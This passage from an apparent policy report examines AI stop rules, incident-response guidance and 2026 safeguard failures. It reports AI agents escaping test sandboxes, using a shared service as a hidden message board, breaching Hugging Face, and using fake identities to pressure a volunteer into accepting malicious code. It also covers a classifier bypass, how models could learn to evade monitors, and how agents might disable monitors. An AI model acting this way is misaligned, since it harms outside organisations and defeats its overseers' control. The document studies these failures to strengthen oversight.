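He judges these texts by a four-part theory of stopping: what can be interrupted, who has the authority to interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. By this standard, a law can impose a firm duty and still leave most of these questions open. The AI Act's stop button provision covers the first part but little of the rest. Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, but that phrase alone specifies none of the other three parts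 either.

The count depends on how one separates a duty to stop from a duty to report or assess, and other lawyers might count six or nine. Only a very different reading would make the law look complete. The survey is separate from Perez's study of AI incidents, in which two language models from different laboratories coded the cases.

### American guidance on monitor outages

Twelve days after the date on Perez's article, three US agencies published guidance that fills some of these gaps. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA) helps protect government networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises operators of critical infrastructure. The NSA lists the guidance as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, dated 16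 October 2026. "Super intelligence" (SI) is the federal government's current name for AI. An executive order directed agencies to use it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

The ten practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers. The most important one for a failed safeguard, reported in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, is that operators should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, control failures, and monitor outages or tampering.

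A company that followed this advice would have decided before noon what its agents do when the monitor crashes, which OpenAI's August rule leaves open. But a shutdown policy doesn't necessarily require a prompt shutdown. One company's policy might be to stop its agents within a minute, and another's to let them run until Friday under light supervision. The Vanguard USA includes no time limit or minimum content.

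The advice is stricter for an agent that misbehaves. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes automatically shutting down the affected agent's run and pausing similar agents. Investigators should then check whether the similar agents were also involved or whether their controls had failed in the same way.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A monitor crash could be a near-miss if the agents had enough access to do harm while the monitor was down, but it is not itself an incident because no agent has done anything.

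"Uninstructed" excludes anything an attacker told the agent to do, for example through a hidden instruction on a web page. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company criticises this exclusion as a blind spot. It may be defensible for statistics, since a hijacked agent needs a different fix from one that misbehaves on its own. But it would be a bad basis for a shutdown policy, because someone watching an agent copy passwords can't tell whether an attacker told it to. The policies that The Vanguard USA describes cover "unintended activity", which seems broad enough to include both cases.

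The practices also cover monitors that fail unnoticed. Operators should attack their own monitors to find weaknesses, keep agents away from monitoring processes and logs, and assume that a model's output may contain something designed to disable the monitor reading it. They should also place canaries, which are traps that send a signal if an agent touches something outside its permitted area and can reveal an escape that the main monitor missed.

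### Restarting, and who signs

The guidance is more detailed on restart conditions than any of the AI rules described so far. Before agents resume after an incident, as National Law Review sets out, the operator should:

- rebuild the weights, code and tools from versions it has verified;
- patch or report the vulnerabilities that the agents exploited;
- check that monitors, logs, network restrictions, permissions and shutdown mechanisms all work;
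- confirm that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it;
- record the decision to restart and the risk that remains.

OpenAI had already used replays before it restored access to its long-running model. The requirement to test the shutdown mechanism is easier to overlook, because after an outage staff will naturally focus on the part that broke, as the Spanair mechanics did.

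Another condition applies only to AI because, unlike a diesel generator at a nuclear plant, a model can learn from how its developer responds to an incident. If the incident happened during training, the operator should recover in a way that neither reinforces the bad behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. For example, if an agent earned a high score by breaking out of its sandbox and the developer restarted training with that episode still in the data, the model would learn that escaping is rewarded. If the developer instead penalised every episode in which the monitor caught something, the model might learn to avoid the monitor.

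To make investigations possible, operators should keep the model's weights and intermediate versions, its environment, and tamper-resistant logs that include the actions the system blocked. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, because a model from the same family might share the blind spots of the one under investigation or be inclined to protect it.

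Senior leadership must be satisfied with the level of risk before a training run, evaluation or deployment starts or resumes. This gives the decision to people who can be held responsible for it, when it might otherwise fall to whoever is on duty. But they are also the people who gain most from restarting, a problem the nuclear rule on safety limits avoids. The American guidance recommends external auditors but, according to these accounts, gives them no power to keep a system shut down.

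Another weakness of the sign-off is that a single risk assessment can cover several runs. That is reasonable while the runs share the same protections. But if the monitor fails halfway through the third run, that run no longer has all the protections the leadership approved. The company should then treat the approval as suspended, at least for the affected run, and its shutdown policy would be a good place to say so.

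### What voluntary guidance can achieve

Companies can't be fined for ignoring the October practices, but the practices could still matter in court. National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a developer or deployer acted reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts and insurers' questionnaires. A company that let its agents run during a monitor outage, without a policy for outages, would then have to explain why it disregarded published federal advice. This gives companies a reason to write a policy, though a weaker one if their lapses rarely injure anyone who can sue.

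TechRadar's contributor complains that the document is written for laboratories and neglects the outsiders their agents affect. By his account, about half of the incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026 affected an outside party. The practices tell operators to notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised, but they give the affected organisations little advice. He notes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach of its government portal. OpenAI had discovered the breach after 54 days, about a month before it notified Australia.

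NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its main handbook on incident response, and may add a section on AI systems that cause harm through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants at the workshop behind this plan warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. If so, a shutdown policy that starts with calling a manager will often be too slow.

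Guidance on incident response from Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that an operator who can't see how far an incident extends may suspend the whole system when suspending a small part would have been enough. The institute therefore wants organisations to judge AI systems partly by how well people can observe and contain them. Better observation and containment would also make stopping less disruptive, so operators might hesitate less before doing it.

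### Amodei's proposal for a power to block

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants some of this to become law. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined five principles for legislation on frontier AI. He rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but wants the industry to slow down enough to proceed safely.

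Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the five principles for regulation proposed by Anthropic's CEO. Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and audit companies. Independent evaluators would get access similar to employees' access.

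Two of the principles would let the authorities block a model. Under the first, they could use a clear procedure to stop its release, its training or its use inside the company if it posed an unacceptable risk to society. Under the second, they could stop training or deployment if a model reached a certain capability level without meeting the matching safety and security standard.

The power over internal use matters most for lapses, because it would cover unreleased models. The rule on matching standards might also cover a failed safeguard, depending on how Congress worded it. A monitor that crashed after deployment would put the developer in breach if the model had to meet the standard for as long as it ran, but not if it had to meet the standard only once, before deployment.

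Even then, an agency with a careful procedure could hardly intervene between noon and four o'clock. In June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable, one of the two models, according to a headline that Perez cites, but it never published the order or stated its legal basis. Companies have good reason to want more process than that, but it would take time, so a law would still need a standing rule for the hours before anyone in government starts reviewing the case.

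There is also no settled threshold for how dangerous a model must be before the government may block it. A confidential Anthropic draft that Politico obtained in October would have let the government block a model only if it threatened over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). California's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures. The Hugging Face attack did far less harm, so a regulator acting on it under such a threshold would have had to show what the same agents might do next. By then, the company might also reasonably dispute the forecast.

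Amodei also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before a much more capable model could help improve its successors. He compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). During the wait, people could learn how the new model behaves, and a developer could rewrite a safety case that described the old one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version that exempts safety research.

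Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. This is therefore an example of a company waiting for better safeguards before it begins training, and is little evidence of what Anthropic would do if a safeguard failed partway through.

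### The objections

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the regulator would become the plan's single point of failure. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never mentions aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the leading laboratories to use their many lawyers to write the rules in their own favour. The June order shows that the worry about officials has some basis. But it supports requiring reasons, deadlines and appeals more than it supports leaving every decision to the developer, because a developer that decides alone whether its own failed safeguard matters is also a single point of failure.

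Critics on the other side say the proposal is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026). A ban would remove the need for rules on running such systems with a broken monitor, but the less powerful systems that remained legal would still need them.

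The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the principles but doubts that they would constrain companies. He doesn't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game, and notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law alongside the policy it really uses. The major laboratories already test their models, but a test constrains nobody unless failing it has consequences. He adds that evaluators have not yet received the full access that "employee-like" implies, partly because companies have trade secrets to protect. These seem the most serious objections here, because an evaluator who can't see the monitoring logs has little chance of finding a lapse that the company hasn't declared.

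President Trump has argued more generally that strict rules could end the United States' lead over China, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. A single wait of 60 to 90 days would equal between a sixth and a half of it, and the wait would recur with each big advance, though a company could still release the model and use it for safety work in the meantime. Amodei proposes widening the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off its remote access to data centres. If that works, American developers could move more slowly without losing the lead. A rule that stopped agents for an afternoon while someone repaired a monitor would reduce the lead far less than any of these waits.

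## May an operator switch safeguards off on purpose?

Reactors, railways and process plants all have rules for switching a safeguard off deliberately, mostly so that people can repair or test it. AI developers have two other reasons to do so. They want to measure what a model can do without safeguards, and they worry about rivals who take fewer precautions.

### Maintenance and upgrades

The software company in the noon case might take its monitor down to install a better version. A nuclear plant could disable equipment for that reason, within the usual time limit, but not merely for convenience. Unlike a plant whose diesel generator has just broken, the company chooses when the gap begins, so it can first let the agents finish their tasks and start no new ones. Or it can avoid the gap by running the old monitor until the new one has caught a set of recorded bad sessions. Running two monitors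 for a few hours costs far less than keeping a permanent spare, so a planned upgrade should rarely leave agents unmonitored.

Some designs don't let engineers switch off a safeguard and keep the system running. OpenAI's Control Room is "fail-closed", as Raj puts it, so an engineer who takes it down for an upgrade also stops the research jobs that depend on it, unless a spare takes over. Someone may then build a bypass to keep the jobs running during maintenance and forget to remove it.

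In August 2026, OpenAI was carrying out a much larger upgrade, moving its research to more secure environments. It kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until they had moved, and gave priority to safety and alignment work. That order makes sense because the results of that work help the company decide whether the rest can restart.

A long maintenance outage may also count as a new deployment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to review any significant change in a model's deployment conditions that makes the existing report on its safeguards no longer reasonably applicable. Its examples are releasing a model's weights and letting customers retrain it. Running a model without a monitor for a month would seem to qualify and running it that way for an hour probably wouldn't, but the framework sets no cut-off.

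### Tests that need safeguards off

A safeguard can hide a dangerous ability from testers as well as attackers. Suppose a model could complete 60 of 100 dangerous tasks but refuses nine times in ten. A tester who leaves the refusals in place would see about six successes and might conclude the model is fairly harmless, while an attacker who bypasses the refusals could use it for all 60. OpenAI therefore runs its capability tests on versions of a model that almost never refuse, and treats even those results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

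This is a good reason to switch off anything that would change the result, but not a monitor that only reads the agents' work and alerts a person, because the score should be the same whether or not anyone is watching. An agent that noticed the monitor might behave differently, but that is a reason to hide the monitor.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models ran without the system prompts, safety classifiers and automatic review that restrain its public products. OpenAI also did not run its monitors, which read a model's reasoning, on the test. The models worked inside a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet, but they had access to a shared service for installing software.

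During training runs in May, agents had begun using that service to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this late that month. In early July the agents' activity took the service down, and OpenAI opened a security incident. Staff closed one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed. The leaders in charge did not know that agents had used the service as a message board, or how much that mattered.

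By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained credentials and some private data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it traced the breach to its own agents. It then paused much of its frontier work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

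OpenAI later found that some of the missing safeguards, ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt, could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Removing the safeguards may have been necessary to measure the model's full ability, but it left containment almost entirely to the sandbox. ZVEI's scheme for machines would not allow degraded operation on a single channel.

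The absence of the monitors is harder to justify, because OpenAI's newer monitoring raised the alarm early in the later replay. OpenAI deliberately ran the model without some safeguards to measure it, but the missing monitoring was a gap that nobody seems to have declared.

The tasks added to the danger. About 22% of them (198) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. A hard test needs some tasks that no model has solved, but an agent with no acceptable way to give up has more reason to look for a way round the rules. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken or impossible task and stopping safely.

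The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar experience the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents from seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents open internet access. The agents ran in virtual machines that kept them away from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out.

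In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to place malicious code in a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs, and Sol in 1 of 35. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so these figures are a poor guide to how often it would happen again.

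AISI had no dedicated monitor watching the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Staff responded quickly to the alert, but for the three days before it, protection depended mainly on strangers on the internet being cautious.

Testers can switch off a misuse filter more safely than the public can, because they are unlikely to misuse the model. Anthropic applied the same reasoning when it released Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, as Perez recounts. But an agent can exceed its instructions even when its user is trustworthy. AISI could be trusted to run the model without the misuse filter, but it still needed something to restrain the agents.

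One answer is to run such tests offline, as OpenAI now does, but the monitor is still necessary. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that the models it set to attack the new boundaries still found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

Offline tests may underestimate what a model can do, because real attackers use the internet, and this could lead a developer to release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs. AISI still allows internet access in tests, but it will now require a justification each time, restrict what agents can reach and watch the tests live. With those precautions, switching off the filters seems defensible.

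### When a rival takes fewer precautions

Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer creates or releases a model of High or Critical capability without comparable protections. It may do so only if it:

- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
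- publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The summary of the clause in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions only a rival's release of a high-risk system. The full text also covers a model that a rival has developed but not released.

OpenAI argues that a reckless rival raises the risk to everyone and leaves careful developers less able to reduce it. This is fairly persuasive when the risk is misuse. A terrorist needs only one model that will help, so once an unfiltered model is freely available, OpenAI's filter protects people much less.

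It is a weak argument for removing a monitor that restrains agents. Suppose that a rival's agents have a 10% chance of causing a disaster this year, and that OpenAI's chance rises from 1% to 3% if it stops monitoring its own. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster goes from

1 − (0.90 × 0.99) = 10.9% to 1 − (0.90 × 0.97) = 12.7%.

The increase is 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2 if the rival did not exist, so the rival's recklessness reduces the added risk by only a tenth. The figures are invented, but the point holds for any two systems that can fail separately. OpenAI's clause does not distinguish between misuse and agents acting on their own.

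The second condition is also looser than it sounds. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Hugging Face breach fell far short of that, so a change that made similar breaches more likely might still satisfy the condition.

The clause also sets no time limit and does not require the company to restore the old requirements if the rival improves. A company that takes a monitor down for maintenance is failing to meet a safety condition that still exists, but lowering the requirement changes the condition itself, so there may be no lapse left to declare or repair. An airline, by comparison, cannot use a competitor's broken instruments as a reason to loosen its own minimum equipment list.

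The requirement to confirm a rival's conduct may be the main restraint. According to InfoCom, in December 2026 OpenAI cited its own pause in training as a costly safety decision made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A company in that position would struggle to confirm a rival's conduct rigorously. OpenAI now favors common standards, so that developers who take more precautions don't fall behind.

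The clause still appears to be in force. OpenAI stated in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 that it would continue to use the Preparedness Framework. By August it was rewriting that document, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but it does not appear to have published a replacement. Even if OpenAI kept the wording unchanged, outsiders might not notice if it lowered the requirement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

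### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. It allowed looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. A revision in October 2024 widened the exception so that Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections.

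In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Under its new policy, the company no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new system as a set of more flexible responses. One executive told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote against "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

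Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, told Time that he found the change understandable but worrying. He feared that without a fixed threshold, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. The old trigger could also give the public false comfort if the company promising to honor it expected to break that promise under pressure.

The company's reasoning is stronger for long pauses than for short ones. If Anthropic stopped for two years and nobody else did, less careful developers might well take the lead. But OpenAI paused some of its training for weeks in 2026, and Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Both companies could evidently bear these delays. Pausing coding agents for an afternoon would delay a company far less, so competition is a poor excuse for running them unmonitored.

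### How permitted exceptions grow

Staff at the Chernobyl nuclear plant had official permission to disable some of the safeguards they switched off. On 25 April 1986 they were preparing to test whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. The test programme required them to disconnect the emergency core cooling system, and they did so at about 2 p.m. A grid controller then asked the plant to keep supplying electricity, and the reactor ran at half power until after 11 p.m. with the system still disconnected.

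When the test finally went ahead, the reactor was at less than a third of the planned minimum power and had too few control rods in the core. It exploded shortly before 1:24 a.m.

INSAG-7, a 1992 report by an international group of nuclear safety advisers, put much of the blame for the Chernobyl accident on the reactor's design, because under some conditions the emergency shutdown could briefly raise the power. The report also withdrew some earlier charges of rule-breaking, because the plant's procedures had allowed operators to block certain automatic shutdowns. It concluded that disconnecting the emergency cooling system had not caused the explosion, but treated the long hours of running without it as a sign of a poor safety culture.

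Staff had agreed to go without emergency cooling for a short test, but the system stayed disconnected for more than eleven hours because somebody else's schedule changed. No rule required them to reconnect it or review their decision. A time limit on that one exception would have made them reconsider the plan, though it would not have prevented the disaster.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes a slower kind of growth. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found erosion on one seal, calculated that there was still a margin, and accepted the damage. Damage on later flights came to look normal because the shuttles returned safely. In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, then waived it for each flight that followed.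 On the cold morning of 28 January 1986, a seal failed and all seven of Challenger's crew died.

Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. In her account, the managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, and each decision seemed reasonable given the one before. But not everyone saw the damage as normal. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters argued against flying in the cold, and their own managers overruled them.

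A run of safe outcomes is weak evidence that an exception is safe. If each flight had a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, the chance of completing 24 flights without one, as the shuttle did before Challenger's last launch, would be

0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.62.

Even with a risk that high, a long safe record is more likely than not. A company whose agents have behaved well through 24 monitor outages has learned about as little from its record.

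AISI's account fits this pattern closely. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier generations of models, and concedes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as capabilities advanced. Its case was in one respect worse than NASA's, because NASA flew much the same rocket each time, while AISI applied the same exception to increasingly dangerous models.

### Does declaring a lapse excuse it?

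NASA documented its waivers, but this did not stop the launches, because a manager with a schedule to keep could sign them. Declaring that a safeguard is off protects little unless someone with less interest in continuing can refuse permission. OpenAI's competitor clause requires a public acknowledgement, but the public has no power to block the decision.

In American aviation, a pilot who inadvertently breaks a regulation and reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations. AI regulators could similarly waive the penalty for a company that promptly reports a crashed monitor, but require a company that switched its monitor off to justify the decision.

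At present, an AI company that discloses a failure has little assurance of leniency. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face breach in August. In November California sued, and its attorney general called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, and publishing a report should not protect a company from legal action. But other developers may conclude they are safer disclosing less, which is a good argument for protecting prompt reports of accidental failures.

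Outsiders also need enough access to check whether the declarations are complete. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That left out the warnings of May and June, and the week after 13 July, when the agents turned to OpenAI's own network. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside assessors, who can access its monitoring systems where their work requires it. ITPro adds that METR will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

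OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework could also help. It requires the company to document why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. If one of those conditions were that the monitor is off, an engineer who switched it off would know that the approval no longer applied. However, the framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, so it probably would not apply to most internal tests, including the one in July.

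Neither Hugging Face nor the volunteer who turned down the malicious code had agreed to take part in a test. An operator can sign a form accepting a risk to its own systems, but it can't accept that risk for outsiders who don't know about the test. A test that can reach the internet therefore needs a stricter standard than one in a sealed environment, and approval from someone who represents those outsiders.

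## What happened when safeguards failed in 2026?

Four of the five cases below ended in a stop of some kind. Some of the lapses had lasted weeks by then, and the companies mostly worked out the conditions for restarting while the systems were down. Most of the facts in the table come from the companies' own accounts, which outsiders have only partly checked.

| | Claude Fable 5, June | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, July and August | OpenAI, September | OpenAI, October |
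|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What lapsed | Misuse filter, through a bypass | Isolation of agents under test | Isolation of agents under test | Isolation of an agent in training | Parts of the internal monitoring |
| Who noticed, and when | Amazon researchers, by 12 June | OpenAI's security tools, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | Anthropic, on 23 July | OpenAI's monitor, within 15 minutes | Not disclosed |
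| Declared to whom | Government to Anthropic, then the public, 12 June | Hugging Face, 20 July; the public, 21 July | Organisations affected, from 27 July; the public, 30 July | The public, within about a week | The public, 20 October |
| What stopped | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every user | The test, then tool-using research work, then some training | Cyber evaluations and higher-risk training | Training and internal use of the most capable models | No stop reported |
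| What kept running | Anthropic's other models | Customer products; later, smaller training runs | Released models and lower-risk training | Customer products, apparently | Not disclosed |
| What allowed restart | A new filter, government tests and an end to the order | Stricter isolation and monitoring, checked job by job | Live blocking, stronger isolation and rules for partners | Attack tests, repairs and no internet access | No restart needed |

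### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers that block requests related to hacking. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that an order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, with no details of the security concern. The order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the less restricted version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone and left its other models running.

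Anthropic disputes that the safeguard failed in any way that mattered. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a request that gets past them will often be harmless. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says Amazon's bypass was such a case. It reports that every other model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and several models from other developers, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order removed Fable but left the public with other models that could do what had caused the alarm.

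The government's case is harder to judge because it never published the order or its evidence. Officials may have reasoned that if someone could find one flaw within days of the release, there could be larger ones. But Anthropic, the government and outside testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the filters before launch, and none had found a bypass that gave access to a wide range of hacking abilities.

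Anthropic also objected that if the government stopped every model with one narrow bypass, hardly any developer could release anything new. It suspects that no filter can yet resist every bypass. A usable safety condition therefore has to specify how severe a bypass must be before a model is stopped, and nobody had written one. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale is based on how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. For the worst class, Anthropic promises to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Amazon's finding would score very low on added ability if Anthropic's tests hold up.

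Access came back in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model, but it also flags more harmless coding requests than before.

Jacobs, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*, adds that Anthropic had earlier rerouted some risky prompts to a weaker model as a stopgap. This compensating measure might have let Fable keep running if the order had allowed it. Amazon, which gave the warning, had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, according to Jacobs, so it had good reason to want Fable on sale.

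The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing unit, examined the old and new safeguards as part of the process. None of the companies in the later cases mention an outside test of the repair before they restarted. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a "fragile truce", which seems fair, since the next dispute could also begin without an agreed threshold.

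### OpenAI's stops in July and August

OpenAI had a chance to halt its agents about two weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the company's research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and saw that the agents were using a shared software service as a message board and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

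When the service went down a week later, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff repaired it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents were on the internet the next day. The repair had fixed the known faults, but the agents still had the same kind of task and the same reason to look for others.

After tracing the Hugging Face breach to its own agents on 20 July, OpenAI widened its stops over several days:

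- On 20 July it ended the active runs, blocked the evaluation from starting again and initially denied research jobs in that environment all outbound network access.
- By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every job using the family of research models behind most of the attack.
- On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference of the main model involved and of models derived from it.
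- On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been handling a little traffic.

The last item shows how hard it can be to complete a shutdown. One member of the family was still running six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down, so their list of what was running must have been incomplete. OpenAI did not introduce Control Room, which tracks research jobs centrally, until November.

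OpenAI also paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reports that it restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then examined each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some needed only the new controls, while others needed further changes. This took longer than restarting everything at once, but it avoided repeating the mistake of 7 July, when the company treated one repair as clearance for all the cyber evaluations.

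OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. That run restarted on 28 August, after the new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. OpenAI reports that the July incident itself did not affect its customer products.

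Before releasing Astra, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation, adding decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in July, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests when it ran without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. However, a model that recognises a decoy may behave better with it than with a real system.

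### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own evaluations. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, after finding transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 runs had led to unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

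The earliest incidents dated from April, so the lapse had lasted at least twelve weeks. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other about whether the test machines were connected to the internet. The machines were connected, although the models were told in their prompts that they weren't. The models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment, so a tool that checked only for escapes might not have detected a problem.

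Six runs in 141,006 are also easy to miss. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the event. If it had read a random 1% of them, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%.

Even a 10% sample would have had slightly less than an even chance. The sampling rates are invented for the example. Live monitoring of every run is safer where a single run can do serious harm. In the worst of the three incidents, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. In another, a malicious software package ran on 15 outside systems.

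The isolation was gone and the usual misuse classifiers had been switched off for the test, so the only remaining safeguard was the model's own restraint. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped on its own, but only after compromising a company's application. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases, but they do show that a model's restraint is a poor substitute for a working barrier. Anthropic conceded in a later assessment that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe.

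Anthropic began notifying the three organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. Neither of the two it could reach had noticed anything.

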